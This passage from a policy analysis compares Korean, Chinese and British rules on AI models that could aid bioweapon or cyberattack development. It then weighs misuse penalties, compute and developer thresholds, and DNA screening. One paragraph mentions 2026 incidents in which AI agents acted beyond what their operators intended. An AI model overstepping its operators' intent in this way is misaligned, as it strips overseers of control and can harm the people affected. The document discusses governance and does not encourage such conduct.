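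The framework is guidance, although China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, wrote that an appendix to it "mandates ultimate human control". A developer would not break the law merely by ignoring this principle. The table separates binding requirements for Chinese providers from guidance.

| Text | Status | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Not named, but providers must act on illegal use they discover |
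| Security requirements (2024) | Technical document that providers use for the security assessment | Mentioned as a long-term concern, with no test |
| Safety framework (2024, revised 2025) | Guidance | Discussed in detail |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended from 2026) | Binding | Bans tools made for intrusion; the article on AI addresses the state |

The authorities could turn the guidance into a requirement fairly easily, because they already examine assistants before launch. They would only have to add weapons and hacking to the list of risks and set much stricter pass marks. South Korea receives reports from developers above its threshold, but it does not examine every public assistant in a comparable way.

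Even a stricter Chinese examination might miss the models that matter most to other countries. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and a company that only uploads a model for download abroad is probably not providing one. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in the second framework about the abuse of open-source models, so Chinese experts are aware of the problem.

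Chinese researchers test for these dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July 2025, measured recent Chinese and American models against two warning levels. No model reached the lower level for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the researchers found no model at the higher level but could not rule out that most had reached the lower one. Those results are more than a year old, and the attacks on simulated networks in 2026 suggest that the finding on cyberattacks no longer holds for the best models anywhere.

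Companies have published less about how they would respond to such results. None of the twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list is based in mainland China, although the Beijing company Zhipu AI promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety policy. Chinese developers may have unpublished internal rules, but outsiders can't check whether they would hold back a model that had become dangerous.

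### A British institute without legal powers

In the United Kingdom, existing regulators apply existing laws when someone uses AI in their field. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, described this to the House of Commons in May 2026 as "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. The approach is based on use but has no single list of high-risk uses. A financial regulator can deal with an unfair credit decision, but no regulator is responsible for an AI assistant that explains a pathogen to someone at home.

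Criminal law does cover the two attackers, since developing a biological weapon and breaking into a hospital's network are both crimes. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for certain computer crimes. A prosecutor would probably struggle to use this section against the developer, which has no particular crime in mind and whose customers are nearly all honest.

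The AI Security Institute fills part of the gap through agreements with developers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to testing before release. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was worried about press reports that some companies had not provided access. Access now seems better, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October 2026 that the institute had once again received major American models before release.

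The institute can test the models it receives, publish its findings and advise ministers, as it did with its results on Claude Mythos Preview. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, sets out what voluntary cooperation does not guarantee:

- access to a new model before release;
- disclosure of incidents;
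- action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The third limit would be the most serious in the example. If the institute tested a model the developer had shared and found that it could guide a novice through the hardest step in making a virus, the developer could still release it. The institute could publish its concerns, which might embarrass the developer, but the developer might then refuse to share its next model.

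Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the institute has tested some of the world's most capable models without any legal orders. Companies get free help from specialists who work with the security services, and they may be franker with scientists than with an authority that can fine them. The committee partly accepts this argument. It wants to keep the institute as a technical body and give the legal powers to a separate regulator.

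New funding could make the relationship closer. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reports that the autumn Budget gave the institute another £120 million and provided £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI will give the initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access. The laboratory could produce the kind of evidence on weapons that is now scarce, but some of the government's research will depend on the companies whose models it wants to examine.

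### Three months of announcements

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September how the government was responding to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended. The institute had reported an incident of its own, after which it stopped the relevant tests, investigated and published the results. Narayan listed new money, security guidance and work on existing cyber rules, but did not announce a bill on frontier AI.

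Narayan wrote that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He meant this partly as reassurance, but it also supports regulation. If companies already know which precautions work and sometimes fail to take them, a law could require those precautions without waiting for new research.

The main legislation in his statement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require organisations in critical services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats. In the example, the hospital might have to protect its server better, but the developer whose assistant found the flaw would have no new duty.

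A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for much more. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that UK law applies mainly when someone deploys AI, so users, rather than designers, are responsible. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. The committee recommended a comprehensive bill that would impose heavier duties on riskier systems and models, and a single AI regulator to enforce it.

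Whether such a bill covered weapons and hacking would depend on how it measured risk. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision. These are largely the concerns behind Annex III, and a British list based on them would leave the same gap. The committee would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, but a much less capable assistant can already help an attacker.

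In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the British government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, quoted his promise to "legislate wherever necessary". It also proposed exploring whether the cyber bill and related rules could cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law requires them to comply.

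Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the October announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation for developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services. In that case the hospital would have to report the attack, but the developer would not have to disclose its assistant's part in it.

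The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own proposals on 18 November, and these are better suited to weapons and hacking. The committee cites a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that malicious actors are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the law the committee wants in the next parliamentary session. A regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. Developers would have to reassess a system if its capabilities changed materially.

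Those powers would let the regulator act on the institute's finding about the novice. The committee wants ministers to decide which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, so that companies no longer set the limits. Ministers would then face the same problem as providers under the EU's Code of Practice, because nobody can yet measure the small probabilities involved in a biological attack. But voters could hold ministers responsible for the choice.

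The committee acknowledges that any British law would have limited reach. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, and Chinese developers increasingly let people download theirs. Britain could ban companies from offering a downloadable model to British customers, but an attacker might already have a copy.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions and taken some of its services offline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he announced a cabinet committee on AI and hopes for an international agreement in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. One of his proposed guardrails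 is to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent tests, so the institute's access remains voluntary.

### The same assistant in three countries

| | South Korea | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use in a listed area; separately, 10²⁶ FLOP and further risk criteria | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | None in an AI law |
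| Weapons or hacking named? | Not in the list or Article 32 | In guidance and advice, but not among the tested risks | In government policy and the institute's work |
| Main duty | Above the threshold, assess and reduce risks and manage incidents | Pass an assessment, register, and act on illegal use | None specific to AI developers |
| Sanction | Fine of up to 30 million won for defying an order | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws | None for refusing a test or releasing a model against advice |
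| Example assistant | Notices and labels | Assessment, registration, and reports on users found breaking the law | Tests if the developer agrees |

China has the most control over the example assistant because it can keep the assistant off the public market, but it would base that decision on questions about subjects other than weapons and cyberattacks. The British institute does ask about weapons and cyberattacks, but it cannot act on the answers. A South Korean duty would apply only if the developer trained a model with about four times as much compute.

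The developer may still test the assistant for both dangers, because the model is above the EU's threshold and most large companies want European customers. If it sells the same version everywhere, people in Seoul and London will benefit from the filters it adds to comply with Article 55. But the article concerns systemic risks in the EU, so the developer could use weaker filters elsewhere. If it left the European market and kept its models below 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have no clear duty in any of the three countries to find out whether those models could help someone make a weapon.

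## Should the law act on the use, the model, the developer or the materials?

A law that acted on only the use, the model, the developer or the materials would leave a large gap. Punishment for misuse usually comes after the attack, and duties on powerful models or large developers miss small specialised models. Screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous design from any model, but it can't stop cyberattacks because they don't involve ordering DNA.

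### Punish the misuser

The simplest approach is to rely on criminal law against people who make weapons or break into networks, without regulating models. It would place no new duties on honest users or developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model lacks context supports this approach, because a court can examine evidence the model didn't have, such as the user's purchases and messages. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 reflected a similar preference for regulating how people use AI.

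Regulating a list of uses is more burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite a Texas bill that would have required risk plans wherever AI materially affected decisions such as hiring. They think it might have applied to a company that merely advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

Punishment comes too late to prevent mass harm, and someone willing to start an epidemic may not fear prison. Supporters of punishing misuse can reply that preparing such an attack is already a crime, so police can intervene early. But the police have to hear about the plan, perhaps from an AI company or a DNA supplier with a duty to report it. Punishment works better against criminals who attack repeatedly, because arresting a gang after ten of a hundred planned intrusions prevents the other ninety.

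### Duties on powerful models

Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 for duties on the most capable models, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute in 2024 as a first filter for finding them. Caputo (2025) explains that compute appealed to regulators because they can track the resources that go into large training runs and roughly predict how capable the next model will be. Governments then have time to prepare, and the burden falls on big companies that can afford it.

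That prediction has become less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better when given more computing time per question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, yet almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it.

Even counting the compute is difficult, because a company might or might not include failed runs or the compute it used to generate artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work from regulators if the rules let them leave out abandoned branches of development.

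These problems matter less if compute only determines which models someone must test. Legislators could instead base the duties on dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities. A law could avoid this by requiring every developer above some other threshold, such as a level of spending, to test its models.

### Duties on the largest developers

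Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They compare these developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A duty on the whole company can cover dangers that no single model presents. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous. The duty could also cover careless vetting of staff, or poor protection of an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal.

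A company's spending is also a proxy for danger. It is easier to check than training compute and changes more slowly, but it is an even weaker guide to what a particular model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this weakness because they mainly want the government to learn about the most advanced AI and want to spare start-ups.

They also do not specify what the companies would have to do. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments, and that no law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is at least a partial exception, since it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. Under a proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, an industry body under government supervision would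 write binding rules for all frontier developers.

### Guard the materials

A biological design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and laboratories often buy the DNA they need from specialist suppliers. Halstead therefore argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that governments should require screening of DNA orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US Congress to require it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The requirement would put little burden on their companies, because the DNA suppliers would do most of the work.

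Some suppliers want the rule too. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at one of them, outlines how screening works:

1. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. It then decides whether to make the DNA.

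DNA has four kinds of building block, called nucleotides, so a stretch of 50 can take 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, forms, and an exact match by chance is almost impossible. False alarms are still common enough to need the second step, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives and vaccine researchers order dangerous sequences for good reasons.

Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but Gammack warns that they may lose orders to competitors that don't. By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

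If 80% of DNA suppliers screened orders and 90% of those suppliers caught a particular dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would still get the DNA 28% of the time. His chances would be much better if he knew which suppliers were lax, so Monrad and colleagues also want that information to be hard to find. Reporting refused orders matters too, because otherwise he could try another supplier.

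### Where the screening rules stand

| | Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy from suppliers that screen | Issued on 5 November; full force in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis suppliers must screen orders and customers | Not law |
| EU Biotech Act | Screening and reporting for "products of concern" | Apparently still a proposal |
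| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024, with no legal duty | Ministers considering legislation |

The American policy is the most detailed. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

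Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to screen. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, S. 3741 would require all suppliers to screen. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall says that the policy applies to new benchtop machines, but that many older ones are already in laboratories and manufacturers don't have to buy them back. Scientists can also alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence.

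The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, mainly to help the health biotechnology industry (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *European biotech act*). The Act would also impose screening and reporting duties, according to BILL, a tracker of legislation. An annex lists the sequences and technologies subject to control. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, also wants recipients of these to be licensed, as governments require for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

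National ministers first debated the regulation in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reported that a committee of Austria's upper house was still discussing it as a proposal in October. It doesn't appear to have become law since.

One option in the United Kingdom is to amend existing law to make suppliers verify that customers are legitimate and report suspicious orders. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the plans, and notes that Britain's efforts will have limited effect without the cooperation of other countries that make DNA.

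China matters most here because it has about 34% of the world's nucleic acid suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. If only the United States required screening, customers could still order from less strict countries. However, Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers, so ChinaTalk wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss screening in their AI talks.

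### Why cyberattacks have no equivalent step

If a model writes a program that exploits a software flaw, an attacker can copy it and send it to the target from an ordinary computer. He doesn't need a factory, and no supplier has a chance to refuse him. A hosting company might close his account, but he can run a small model on his own machine.

For cyberattacks, the closest substitute for screening DNA orders is to patch the target's software before an attacker reaches it. This is harder to organise, because a DNA supplier can stop an order by itself, while thousands of organisations may each have to install the same patch.

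Suppose organisations take *τ* days on average to install a patch, and each is equally likely to do so on any given day. The share still exposed *t* days after the patch appears is then

*e*^(−*t*/*τ*).

If organisations take 30 days on average to patch, 37% are still exposed when an attacker needs 30 days to develop a working attack. If AI cuts the attacker's time to three days, 90% are still exposed. Halving the average patching time to 15 days only reduces this to 82%. To get back to 37%, organisations would have to patch in three days on average, ten times faster than before.

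The UK is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million into a "National Cyber Shield", according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Project Glasswing showed that repairing flaws already takes longer than finding them. A law could set deadlines for software makers to supply patches and for hospitals or water companies to install them. Small organisations would need help, since a rushed patch can break the systems they depend on.

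### The same four cases

The table applies each approach to four models. One is a protein model that a university trained on a modest budget and released. Another is someone else's model that a small security firm tuned for hacking. The other two come from large developers. The frontier assistant runs on its developer's servers, and anyone can download the open model.

| | Punish the misuser | Duties on powerful models | Duties on the largest developers | Screen DNA and patch software |
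|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier assistant | Usually after the harm | Tests and safeguards before release | Tests, safeguards and company-wide security | Helps against both dangers |
| University's protein model | Usually after the harm | Below the compute line and hard to test | University spends too little | Stops designs that the software recognises |
| Small tuned cyber model | Only if police can find the attacker | Below the compute line, though testable | Firm spends too little | No order to screen, but patches help |
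| Open model, copied and altered | Usually after the harm | Effective only before release | Effective only before release | Works whatever users change |

The duties on models and developers work best for the frontier assistant, because its developer can test it, monitor accounts and change the safeguards later. They work much less well for the university, because training a protein model like the open version of ESM3 takes less than a three-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold, and a university won't spend $1 billion on it.

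A capability threshold could in principle cover the protein model. But such tools are hard to test safely, so Halstead suggests that governments regularly review published research for signs of dangerous abilities instead of testing the tools. This is safer, but it only covers tools that scientists have written about.

The cyber model is easier to test because a regulator could run it against a simulated network. But the regulator would have trouble finding out that the model exists, because a small firm can tune one in private with little compute.

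Once an open model is released, duties on its developer no longer help, because nobody can recall the copies. Screening still works when someone using the model orders dangerous DNA, and a patched server still resists the attack the patch was meant to stop.

### Where the approaches combine and conflict

Most of these measures can operate together. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports the research organisation RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough, so governments should combine restricted access, screening, detection and deterrence. If an assistant's safeguards stopped 80% of attempts to obtain a dangerous design and screening independently stopped 72% of the resulting orders, 5.6% of attempts would get past both. If attackers used an open model without safeguards, screening alone would let 28% through.

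A law can also combine triggers. SB 53 already pairs a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A legislator who wanted Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-wide duties could add them without repealing the tests for individual models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to exempt small developers, partly so that regulators can concentrate their limited expertise. That makes sense while a few rich companies build the most dangerous general models, but it would also exempt the universities and small groups that build many biological tools. Including them would burden mostly harmless research, and Halstead notes that some developers might move abroad to avoid the rules.

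Supporters of screening also disagree with people who want to restrict the design tools. *Position*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that screening is insufficient because it relies on lists of known pathogens, while AI can design new ones. It proposes an international registry of biological design tools that would let only vetted users run the most powerful ones, similar to export controls on other dual-use technology.

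But screening software can improve. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers found in 2025 that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade it in computer tests, and the software's makers issued fixes before the study appeared. The researchers did not show that the proteins would be dangerous. Halstead would start with mandatory screening and regular reviews of the evidence, and consider requiring government approval for especially risky tools later. Approval would come too late for models that universities have already published, so suppliers would still have to recognise whatever people design with them.
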